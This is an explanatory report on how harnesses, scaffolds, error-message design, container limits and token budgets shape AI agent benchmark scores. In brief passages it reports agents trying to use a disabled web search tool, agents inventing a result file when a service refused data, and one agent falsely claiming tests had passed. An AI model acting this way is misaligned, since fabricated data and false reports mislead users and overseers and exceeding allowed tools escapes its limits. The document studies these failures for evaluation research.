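ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so the small differences in the right-hand column mean little. The gap between the columns is at least 35.9 points, which is far too large and consistent to dismiss for the same reason.

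In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using earlier work. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter.

OpenAI had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official setup was holding its models back. The harness in use that July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only a record of moves and brief notes, and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the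 output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score and doesn't report how much each setting contributed, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

Neither setting contains a hint about any game. The adapter gives the model back what it had already worked out, so a developer didn't supply the method behind Astra's 99.9 percent. The adapter is a general scaffold, fitted to one company's models.

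ARC Prize nonetheless treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure. Every company's model gets the same minimal interface and the same information about the game, and each has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter is for measuring how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

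The same interface can still handicap some models more than others. When the harness discards earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning probably loses more than one trained to write full notes. Similarly, Qwen lost more than other models when Goose lacked the tool Qwen expected. The Standard harness tests models under consistent conditions, but its ranking partly reflects which models take good notes.

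Readers who compare scores across the two harnesses will misjudge progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that harness. So 54.9 points of the apparent 92.1-point improvement are the difference between the two models in the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 come from changing the harness and reasoning setting.

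ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a research scaffold in which the model can write and run code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then separate programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Astra devised this method itself, so more software around a model doesn't necessarily mean that a developer did the adapting.

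### Hand-built scaffolds on unfamiliar games

Before the benchmark's release, ARC Prize tested whether hand-built scaffolds would work beyond the games their builders had seen. It hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then ran those scaffolds on the full public set of 25, which the researchers had not had access to. A Duke University team's scaffold, which let the model run Python code over its own history of moves, solved all three of the original games with about as many actions as people needed.

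The Duke scaffold helped greatly on one game that was unfamiliar to the Duke team and not at all on another. On a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without the scaffold and 97.1 percent with it. On BP35, it scored 0.0 percent both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones, but these results support only the narrower conclusion that a scaffold can transfer fully to one new environment and not at all to another. The paper gives no other scores from this test, so it's unclear which outcome is more common.

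A perfect score on the public games doesn't show that an agent can adapt. ARC Prize released a scaffold that gets 100 percent on all of them by replaying human players' moves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own scaffold, compared with 30.16 percent on the official leaderboard. ARC Prize keeps its test games away from outside developers, so the higher score presumably comes from the public ones. The scaffold may well be general, but a score on games that anyone can study beforehand can't establish that.

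### An instruction to stop and report

A much smaller change than a hand-built scaffold can also help. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran the same Codex-based agent with two versions of one instruction. The Baseline version told the agent to keep working until it completed the task. The Stop-and-report version told it to continue only while it could "proceed confidently", and to stop and report any problem, ambiguity or unexpected issue before taking further action.

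The report went to a script rather than a human. The script replied with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the environment description if necessary, and the agent continued in the same conversation. The reply contained no advice about the problem, so any benefit came from the pause, the reminder or the extra thinking.

Rodionov also tested two agents built for ARC-AGI-3. One was the Stop-and-report agent with a script that restarted a level whenever the agent lost. The other was a specialised agent that sorted its observations by level and attempt and had to keep a written account of how the game worked. The scores below are averages over the 25 public games.

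| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

Stop-and-report helped in all four rows, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. The restart script is the closest thing here to a rule for getting past an obstacle. The agent had already read that it should restart after losing and avoid restarting otherwise, so the script added no information. Handing the decision to the script still closed 34 to 60 percent of the gap to the specialised agent. An agent can evidently know the right response to a setback without reliably carrying it out, and a scaffold can make up for that weakness.

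Even the Baseline agent had help that the official harness does not provide. Rodionov's description of the environment explained what each button usually does and how the levels are structured. The agent also received every frame as both a picture and text, and could write its own programs. This help probably explains much of the difference between the agent's 89.6 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and the 38.3 percent that OpenAI reported for the same model on the same games.

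AGI Maze, a game-like benchmark of grid labyrinths, is a better test of whether the new instruction generalizes. Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and did not use the mazes to choose it. On 106 labyrinths, scored by a similar measure of efficiency, Stop-and-report did better in seven of eight comparisons, with differences from −0.2 to +5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the differences ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points with no clear direction.

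These are averages over few repetitions. Rodionov ran three evaluation blocks per condition, each a single pass through the whole set of tasks. In 15 of 8,424 task runs, according to the logs, agents tried to use a web search tool that was supposed to be off. Rodionov threw out all five affected blocks and did not replace them, which left five conditions with two blocks each. One was the specialised agent with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, and the other four were Stop-and-report conditions on AGI Maze and Terminal-Bench. The comparison between Baseline and Stop-and-report on ARC-AGI-3 still has all three blocks per condition.

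On ARC-AGI-3, Stop-and-report also raised token costs by 2 to 52 percent, and with GPT-5.5 at high effort the specialised agent cost almost seven times as much as Baseline. Rodionov did not compare the agents at equal cost, so part of each gain may come from more thinking rather than a better procedure.

### Separating general gains from prepared answers

To measure how much of a scaffold's gain its builders prepared in advance, an evaluator can build the scaffold on one set of environments, freeze it, and then test the model with and without it on environments the builders have never seen. In an invented example, a scaffold raises the score from 20 to 80 percent on the practice set and from 20 to 35 percent on the unseen set. The gain is 60 points on the practice set but 15 on the unseen set, so only a quarter of it carried over.

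Comparing gains in this way is safer than comparing raw scores, because the two sets may not be equally hard. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones. But in its current testing policy, ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the semi-private set used for its official scores, and that it expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. A raw difference between the sets could therefore reflect difficulty, preparation or both.

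Testing an agent on unseen games from the same benchmark can reveal memorised moves, but only a different benchmark can reveal a method that happens to suit every game of that type. This is why Rodionov's maze results are informative. The environments also have to stay unseen. ARC Prize must send its semi-private games to AI companies' servers to test their models, so it requires the companies to agree to retain no data. It keeps another 55 games for its competition under tighter restrictions.

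A model can also learn prepared answers in training, and changing the scaffold won't remove them. During a test on an earlier ARC benchmark, Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used the benchmark's mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the mapping. ARC Prize inferred that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It therefore made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones, since a model can train on millions of imitations of any game whose style is known.

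A deployer may not care whether the model or the scaffold did the adapting. A company that compiles the same import table from the same two services every month wants a complete table, and a written fallback rule is probably cheaper and more dependable than the model's judgement. ARC Prize accepts that specialised scaffolds are economically valuable and keeps a separate community leaderboard for them. When evaluators try to estimate what a determined deployer could achieve, a score from a general scaffold may be too low.

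But the company's rule covers only the obstacles its developer foresaw. If something else goes wrong at night, when no developer is available, the outcome again depends on the model. To learn how the company would do in both cases, an evaluator needs to test its tuned scaffold on the obstacles it was built for and on new ones, and report the two scores separately.

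## Tools, error messages and computing resources

When a data service rejects the import agent's request for May, the agent can't inspect the service to find out why. It sees only the text its tool returns, and if the tool returns April's figures labeled as May's, the agent may never notice that anything went wrong. The design of a tool therefore affects how hard an obstacle is to diagnose, and an evaluator who builds the tools for a test sets that difficulty, often without intending to.

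ToolMaze's explicit and implicit transient faults can be compared directly, because both call for a retry and they differ only in what the tool returns. When the prompt warned of tool failures, the nine models Zhu and colleagues tested recovered on average from 81 percent of the explicit faults they met, but only about 28 percent of the implicit ones.

### Naming the fault and prescribing the remedy

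An error message can report only that something failed, or it can also include the cause or instructions for what to do next. An agent given only the cause still has to choose a response, which is a large part of what an adaptability test is meant to measure. If the message includes instructions, the test mostly measures whether the agent can follow them.

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared these kinds of message. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Xu and Wu replayed tasks from an existing tool-use benchmark up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and let five OpenAI models continue from the same saved state with different error texts. The agents could use the benchmark's tools but had no terminal, browser or clock. Each of seven failure types had 24 scenarios,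 and each model ran every scenario three times with each error text. Average recovery rates for four of the failure types, in percent, were as follows.

| Type of failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a general remedy | Cause and the exact tool to call | Cause and a step the agent can't take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | 82 | 81 |
| Expired credentials | 61 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 45 |
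| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 28 | 53 | 0 |
| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 6 | 88 | 8 |

The error message's wording made little difference when the mistake was in the agent's own call, presumably because the agent could see the faulty call in its record. It mattered much more when the fault lay elsewhere. When credentials had expired, naming the cause raised recovery by 21 points, and prescribing the remedy added only 2 more, because most models could work out the remedy once they knew the login had lapsed. When a permission was missing, naming the cause didn't help at all. The remedy was to log in again with the same credentials, which isn't an obvious response to a refused permission.

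In the rate-limit row, a more informative message lowered recovery from 59 to 5 percent. Agents that read only "Operation failed." often tried again, and the test environment accepted the second call immediately. Agents told of a rate limit usually stopped. They had no way to wait, and Xu and Wu note that stopping is a standard response to such an error. The low score therefore reflects the scoring rule as much as any weakness in the models.

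An error message can also hurt recovery by suggesting a fix that its reader can't use. Xu and Wu examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers and found that 949 included a next step. About half of these steps were right only under conditions the server couldn't check, such as whether the reader had a terminal. When an expired-credentials message asked for a terminal command, average recovery fell from 82 to 45 percent. GPT-6 Astra's recovery fell the most, from 75 to 6 percent. Astra had a login tool, but in 48 of the 68 runs that it ended without a repair, it left the problem to the user. Deleting the unusable step before the models read the message brought average recovery back to 82 percent.

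An evaluator who tested Astra with only that message would conclude that it can hardly ever recover from an expired login, while one whose message named only the cause would conclude that it usually can. Xu and Wu tested only OpenAI models, so the size of the effect in other models is unknown.

An agent that diagnoses a fault correctly may still fail to repair it. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) asked models to repair faults in online systems made up of many small services. The models struggled mainly with choosing a suitable repair and expressing it as a valid plan, rather than with locating the affected service. A test that supplies the diagnosis can therefore still be hard, but it doesn't measure whether the agent can find the cause itself.

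### The same error in a different place

The position of an error message can matter as much as its wording. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They divided errors into four kinds:

- **Transient:** the agent should repeat the same call.
- **Fixable:** the agent should correct the value that the error names and call again.
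- **Unrecoverable:** the agent should stop and tell the user.
- **Ambiguous:** there is no single right response, as when a file is missing.

The conversation sent to a model consists of labeled user messages, model replies and tool results. Woo and colleagues varied how an error appears in this conversation in four ways. They either left the error in the tool result or had the software restate it in a user message as a note from the tool system. They included or omitted a sentence of guidance. They kept the failed call and its result in the conversation or deleted them. They also either attached the note to an existing message or put it in a new one after the failure.

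In the first study, six models each faced 60 invented scenarios covering three kinds of error but not ambiguous errors. When the software moved the error to a user message, it also deleted the failed call and its result. The table shows how often each model correctly repeated a call after a transient error, in percent.

| Model | Error in tool result | Same, with guidance | Error moved to user message | Same, with guidance |
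|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 43 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 23 | 95 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the error appeared in its usual place, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases. Moving the error raised that rate to at least 95 percent, even though the software added no advice.

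After unrecoverable errors, moving the error in the same way without guidance cut correct stopping from 100 to 30 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 60 percent for Qwen3-8B. The move seems partly to have made both models more likely to call again whatever the fault, so better recovery from transient faults doesn't mean that the models had become better at telling faults apart. A test with only transient faults would show a pure improvement.

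Adding guidance restored correct stopping for both Qwen models, but not for Llama-3.1-8B. That model stopped in only 2 percent of cases with the error in its usual place, and never when the software deleted the failed exchange and restated the error. It still stopped in 0 of 60 cases after the instruction "Do not call any tool again." was added. When the software kept the failed exchange and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

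The second study, with all 13 models and new scenarios, found the same problem in a much larger Llama model, Llama-3.3-70B. It stopped after 95 percent of unrecoverable errors in the original form. That fell to 2 percent when the software deleted the failed exchange and added the note, but rose to 100 percent when the software kept the exchange and put the same note in a new user message. Keeping the exchange made little difference for most of the other models. On average, keeping it was better by 3.9 points for the smaller models and 5.3 points for the larger ones, but nearly all of that came from the Llama models.

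Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 places in recorded sessions of a real coding agent. When the failed exchange was kept and the note added, two Qwen models chose a correct action 34.4 percentage points more often than with the original form. They were still right only 56 and 58 percent of the time, well below their scores in the invented scenarios.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found nearly the opposite problem in much smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When a model chose among four possible actions, the record of a malformed call that had failed raised the chance of choosing that call again from 6 to 54 percent. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76 percent of the underlying effect. Exact repeats were most common when the failed attempt was deleted, because this put the model back in the situation that had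 led to the mistake.

Model size probably explains the difference. Woo and colleagues applied Gumaan's measure to their own scenarios and found that, on average, a recorded failure made a model less likely to repeat the same call. It made repetition more likely in only about 12 percent of cases. The tiny models tended to repeat calls that could not work, while most of the larger ones failed to repeat calls that would have worked. An evaluator who records errors the same way for all models will therefore help some and handicap others.

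### Effects on whole tasks

An agent can choose the right next action and still fail the task, so Woo and colleagues tested whole tasks. They built their preferred form of error message into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine had to recognise and classify errors from their wording, then restate them with guidance in a new user message. The table shows the percentage of ToolMaze tasks that the models passed with this feature off and on.

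| Fault | Three models of 7–8B, off | On | Two models of 32B and 70B, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 60.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| Explicit transient | 2.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Explicit permanent | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 62.0 |

Across the two kinds of explicit error, success rose by 14.2 points for the smaller models (95 percent interval 10.0 to 18.3) and by 10.5 for the larger ones (4.0 to 17.0). When there was no fault, the differences were within noise.

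Woo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores for correct actions measure how models respond to guidance, not how well they diagnose faults unaided, so these gains are not evidence of better diagnosis. For a transient fault, the guidance includes the words "retrying the same call is expected to succeed", and a run passes in ToolMaze only if the model calls the failed tool again. For a permanent fault, the guidance is to stop. The tasks in this test had only one route, so stopping counted as a pass and the model never had to find an alternative.

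The engine gave correct guidance for only 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9 percent and none for the rest. When Woo and colleagues supplied the exact type of every fault and put the matching guidance in the tool result, success was another 16.8 points higher for the smaller models and 18.5 for the larger ones. Better information about the fault more than made up for placing the guidance in the tool result, which the first two studies had found to be a weaker position. A deployer who controls the tools can often supply that information, because a tool's code may record why a call failed.

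Tools can also diagnose silent faults. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment with a monitor that checks each result and attaches a note saying what is wrong and which recovery tools are available. The monitor raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9 to 28.1 percent across four models. Because the note contains both a diagnosis and a list of recovery tools, the overall gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

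On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the engine's feature had no measurable effect. The benchmark has 24 multi-turn tasks and scores how closely the final state of the environment matches the correct one. On visible errors, the score changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. The engine classified one visible fault, a missing tool, as ambiguous and gave no guidance for it. This lack of guidance can't fully explain the result, because supplying the exact kind of fault did no better. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the final state of a long task. The models also already scored about 80 percent, so they had less room to improve.

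The last test used a real coding agent, Qwen Code, with two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it with tests. In one condition, the service refused every request with a 403 error, so the agent could only produce a result file by making up the data.

With the feature on, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs, made one request per run and never wrote a result file. With it off, the agent wrote an invented file in two of six runs with the smaller model and three of six with the larger one. An automatic keyword check counted seven of these 12 runs as reporting the problem. Woo and colleagues read the final messages and found that in one of the seven the agent claimed the tests had passed, in another it only listed possible causes, and in two it reported the error but left an invented file behind.

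The agent saw the 403 error whether the feature was on or off. The feature restated the error, added that neither retrying nor changing the call would help, and included the instruction "Tell the user what happened." The result therefore shows that a clear notice with an instruction can stop an agent from inventing data, but it doesn't show that the notice alone would. This may not matter to a deployer, who can easily add the instruction. For an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is honest about refusals without prompting, the relevant condition is the one with the feature off.

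When the service failed only twice and then recovered, the larger model passed all six tasks with the feature on and three with it off. The smaller model passed two with it on and three with it off. Each model ran only six tasks per condition, once each, so differences of one or two tasks mean little. All three studies used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This makes runs repeatable but doesn't show how results vary under the random sampling that many deployed systems use. All the models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

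### Memory limits and crashes

Some test failures come from obstacles the evaluator didn't intend. Evaluators usually run a coding agent in a container, an isolated environment with a fixed share of a machine's memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 this way, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

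Container software has two memory settings, a guaranteed amount and a limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommends for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard's provider lets containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent of runs under strict enforcement to 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5 percent with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

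About two thirds of the gain came from the most generous settings. Up to three times the recommended resources, the success rate changed no more than noise would explain, since most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes can account for less than half of the rise. Anthropic's explanation is that extra resources let the agent use methods that need them, such as installing large software packages.

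One task that involves fitting a statistical model shows how a resource limit can favour some agents. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

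Exceeding this memory limit kills the whole container, so the agent gets no error message and cannot try again. The strict setting therefore favors models whose first choice happens to use little memory, and it doesn't test whether the others could have adapted. The limit could have been a fair test of adaptability if the installation alone had failed with an out-of-memory error, because the agent could then have switched to the method that uses less memory.

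The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. The score on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points with five times as much memory. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction across its own models, but it hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount of resources and the limit separately, and advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

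An evaluator also has to know that a task is possible. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 43 percent of the defective tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the benchmark's release. In 29 percent, the computing environment was at fault, often because it allowed too little memory or time. To fix these limits, the team measured what a known correct solution and its checker needed and allowed at least 1.5 times as much.

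To an agent, a package that is no longer available looks the same as an obstacle planted by an evaluator, but the evaluator can know in advance whether a planted obstacle has a workaround. Running a known solution with the obstacle in place would extend the audit's check to adaptability tests. It would also separate tasks where the agent should find a workaround from tasks where it should stop.

When a run crashes, the evaluator must decide whether to count it. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), the software that launches runs repeats one only after an infrastructure failure, such as a dropped connection to the model's provider. It never repeats a run to improve a poor answer, since that would let the agent keep the best of several tries. It also reports scores with and without the repeats, so readers can see how much the repeats changed the result.

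An adaptability test needs to distinguish planted timeouts from accidental ones, which can look identical in the agent's record. The evaluator can tell them apart by logging every fault that the test injects. The score should include any planted fault that the agent saw and could respond to, however badly the agent handled it, but exclude crashes that ended the run before the agent could respond, at least when the purpose is to compare models.

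Accidental obstacles can outweigh the effect under study. In the first version of Woo and colleagues' coding test, some folder names contained Korean characters, which the models had to copy into file paths. Some tool calls broke off in the middle of a path, and others misspelled it. Even with no planted fault, the pass rate was 67 points lower with the error-handling feature on than with it off. After Woo and colleagues renamed the folders and repeated the runs, the difference shrank to 8 points, well within noise.

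## Token, step and time budgets

Every test has a cap, a point at which the software stops the run even if the agent hasn't finished. Suppose the import agent may make 20 tool calls. By the 12th, it has the figures for January to April and has been refused those for May. It then learns that the service has closed, finds the second service, and is working out how to query it when the 20th call ends the run. The evaluator records a failure because the table is incomplete, and would record the same for an agent that spent its last eight calls repeating the refused request.

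### What a cap cuts off

The agent in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) searches a database of linked facts and must answer once its tool calls run out. On 258 questions, a cap of 10 calls cut off 118 searches, while a cap of 30 cut off 11. Accuracy was 63.6 percent with a cap of 10, rose sharply up to 30, and then stayed flat up to 50. Some of the searches cut off at 10 calls must still have produced correct answers, because only 54 percent of searches ended on their own.

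Recovering from an obstacle takes extra turns, and each turn uses more tokens than the one before. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of coding agents came mainly from rereading the record of the run on every turn, not from the text the model wrote. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens over a run of 20 turns. Five more turns to get around an obstacle bring the total to 325,000, so 25 percent more turns use about 55 percent more tokens.

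Longer tasks tend to hit a token cap first because they need more tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. Token use grew as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

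AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six cyber tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

### Tokens, turns, hours and dollars

Evaluators cap tokens, turns, time or money, and no fixed rate converts one into another. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI converted the turn limits on SWE-Bench Pro's leaderboard and the time limits on TerminalBench's into tokens. They counted the tokens their own runs had used by the point where each limit would have stopped them. On SWE-Bench Pro, 50 turns came to 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to 16 million, so five times as many turns took 34 times as many tokens. On TerminalBench, ten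 minutes came to 932,000 tokens and 3.3 hours to 7.3 million, so 20 times as much time took only eight times as many tokens. Other models or scaffolds would give different rates.

Time limits are especially hard to compare. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) points out that elapsed time includes delays in the model service and the evaluator's software. A system that runs several agents in parallel can also use more tokens in an hour than a single agent.

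A token limit needs to specify how tokens are counted, because they differ in price. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each run 5 million weighted tokens and 10 hours. An output token counts twice as much as a new input token, and a cached token, which the provider has already processed and stored, counts a tenth as much as a new one. If a new input token counts as one, a run that reads almost nothing but cached text could use nearly 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues instead count every token equally.

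Changes that save money can also make runs slower. In *Beyond Compaction* (2026), shrinking the text kept by the scaffold from over 120,000 tokens to about 50,000 made runs up to three times cheaper without a measurable loss of accuracy. But tasks took up to twice as long, because the agent had to re-examine code. An evaluator who limits time rather than spending might therefore prefer keeping more text.

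A turn limit does not firmly control spending. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with the security firm Irregular in which agents were allowed 1,000 turns. The average run cost less than $1 on easier tasks and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. A dollar limit is closest to what a deployer faces, but it allows more tokens for a cheap model than for an expensive one, and that allowance changes whenever prices do.

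### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much higher scores would go if evaluators raised the token cap well above the usual level. They ran three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI results from two cyber benchmarks, with ten models on one and five on the other. The cap was 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and 10 to 30 million on the other four main benchmarks. For the cyber benchmarks, it was 50 million on a suite of 71 short tasks and up to 100 million on a simulated network called The Last Ones.

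All the main tests used one simple ReAct scaffold. Whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, compaction replaced the earlier turns with the model's own summary. Each model ran every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without, and could keep submitting new answers in both cases.

The researchers then built a capability curve. For run *i*, let *s* be the best score the agent ever received and κ the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. At a budget of *t* tokens,

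score of run *i* at *t* = *s* if κ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The curve shows the share of runs that have solved the task within each token budget. If three of four runs solve the import task, after 2, 4 and 9 million tokens, and the fourth never does, the curve is at 25 percent at 2 million tokens, 50 percent at 4 million and 75 percent at 9 million. One long run therefore gives a score for every smaller budget, so the evaluator doesn't need to repeat the test at each one.

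To find out whether a curve is still rising where the test stops, McFadyen and colleagues compute its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap ÷ 2)) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Here *y* is the score in percent. If an agent scores 57 percent at a cap of 5 million tokens and 60 percent at 10 million, the slope is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If that rate continued, the agent would score about 70 percent at 100 million, but we can't tell from the formula whether it would continue.

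McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as plateaued when its slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase, so the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. This threshold is strict for the amount of data. Each model has 860 runs on TerminalBench with both feedback conditions pooled, so three successes in the last doubling are enough to count as continued growth. One success is enough on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, because the study used only 12 of them.

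By this definition, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the short cyber tasks were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, all six had plateaued within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models plateaued early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

### Uneven gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows how much the average score rose between the typical budget in published evaluations and the study's cap. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of the usual budget range. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

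| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Cap, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The paper gives a margin of ±11.0 points for the gain on FrontierMath and ±10.4 for the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. These are presumably standard deviations across models, which would mean that some models gained much more than 12 points and others almost nothing.

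TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because its cap is only 1.4 times the starting budget. It appears to have nearly plateaued in the fourth column, but the fifth column shows that it hasn't. HealthBench scores barely changed even with more than 600 times the usual budget.

AISI's blog post reports a much larger gain on software tasks, about 25 percent on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but does not specify whether this is in percentage points. The two results are compatible because they start from different budgets. The blog post measures the gain from raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The 7.3 million tokens in the table correspond to 3.3 hours, the longest time TerminalBench allows for any task. Its median limit is only 15 minutes, much closer to the ten minutes that corresponded to 932,000 tokens. An evaluator who applies the benchmark's ordinary limits is therefore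 probably near the blog post's starting point and will miss most of the gain.

When agents received feedback on their answers, 39 percent of failed runs on TerminalBench used up all 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1 percent of failed runs used up their 30 million. Nearly all the rest stopped because the agent kept submitting the same answer, so a higher token cap alone could have done little to help them.

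### Budgets and the measured speed of progress

A cap can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI tracks progress with a cyber time horizon, which works like METR's but requires a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. The fitted trend for models released over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten an eight-month doubling time to five months.

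The trend steepens because newer models gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from newer models solving more tasks and solving the same tasks more consistently, rather than from using fewer tokens per task. On FrontierMath, for instance, newer models solved many more problems but didn't use significantly fewer tokens on the ones they could solve. A token cap chosen for an older model can therefore prevent a test from measuring much of what a newer model can do, even if the newer model uses tokens just as efficiently.

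The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the 2-hour one. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the figure is an extrapolation from a handful of tasks. AISI earlier wrote that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimate uses a penalised fit, which can produce a finite answer even when a model solves nearly every task, but that answer depends partly on the penalty. The direction of the effect is well supported, since AISI also saw one recent model's horizon rise from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks.

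AISI accepts that the low cap understates what models can do. It still uses the cap for its long-running trend because a fixed cap keeps results comparable over time and the strongest models still fail some tasks under it.

### Long cyber tasks

In its joint work with Irregular, AISI gave agents 50 million tokens per attempt. The agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the last.

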